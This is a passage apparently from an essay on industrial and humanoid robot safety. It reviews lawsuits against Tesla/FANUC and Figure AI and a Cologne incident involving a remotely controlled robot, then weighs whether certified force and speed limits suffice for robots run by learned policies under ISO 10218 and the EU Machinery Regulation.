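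Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, is suing Tesla and the robot maker FANUC over an injury at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, in July 2023. Rohrlich (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, Hinterdobler was helping an engineer take a robot apart. While the engineer tried to remove the motor at its base, the arm "suddenly and without warning released with great force" and struck Hinterdobler. He is seeking $51 million. Manufacturing Dive reports that the case moved to a federal court in September 2025 and that Tesla sought to have it dismissed, arguing that workers' compensation law bars the claims.

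These allegations do not indicate that a learned policy was involved. It is unclear whether the robot had a force or speed limit in normal operation, but a limit that works through the motors could hardly have restrained an arm whose motor was being removed. Protecting people during such work depends on first supporting the arm and releasing stored energy.

In the second case, Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns. According to the law firm DDG's summary, he alleges that the Figure 02 robot could exert far more force in impact tests than it takes to fracture an adult skull, and that a robot narrowly missed an employee when it struck a refrigerator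 hard enough to leave a deep dent. Gruendel also says that the company had no formal system for tracking such incidents and that he recommended keeping a certified emergency stop. Figure disputes the allegations.

If the test results are as Gruendel describes, any force limit on the robot was too high to protect a person's head. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) classifies the robots as AI-controlled, but it is unclear whether a learned policy was controlling the robot during the tests or the refrigerator incident.

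In October 2026, police in Cologne, Germany, seized a robot that had groped a 16-year-old girl and began investigating possible sexual harassment. Police said two young men were controlling the robot, according to AsiaOne's *Police seize robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026). If so, people chose the movement, not a learned policy. It is unclear whether the robot had a force or speed limit, but the harm lay in the touch itself, which even a very strict limit would have allowed.

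### Are certified limits enough?

Some engineers would certify the limits on force, speed and workspace once, then let any policy run within them. The main advantage is that the limits hold for every command, so nobody has to predict what the policy will do. A manufacturer can also retrain the policy without repeating the safety assessment. The Machinery Regulation seems to allow this, because an unplanned software change counts as a "substantial modification" only if it creates a hazard or raises a risk enough to require new protective measures. A new policy under unchanged limits would often not meet that definition.

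The opposing view is that a robot's risk also depends on its task, its tool and the place where it works. ISO 10218 reflects this view in its structure. Part 1 treats the robot as an "incomplete machine", according to ISO (2025), and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the machines around the robot. At the same speed and force, an arm carrying a blade poses a different hazard from one carrying a foam pad, and working beside a hot stove changes the hazard again.

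For a robot that does one job, certified limits can be enough. In the clip experiment, the tool and the workpiece never change, so an engineer can examine every edge and pinch point in advance. The policy controls only the arm's motion, which the limits restrict.

A general-purpose robot also decides what to pick up and where to take it. A fixed program can keep it within its movement space, but no force or position sensor can detect whether it is still doing its defined task. A robot told to pass someone a screwdriver might pass a kitchen knife, blade first, while staying within every limit.

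Designers can restrict that choice in some workplaces. If the robot uses only tools from an electronically coded holder, a safety controller can apply a certified speed and force limit to each tool and refuse any that the risk assessment did not cover. This does not work in a kitchen, where the gripper can pick up anything within reach. A camera system could learn to recognise knives and block the grasp, but on the broader reading of the Machinery Regulation it would be a learned safety component and would itself need independent assessment.
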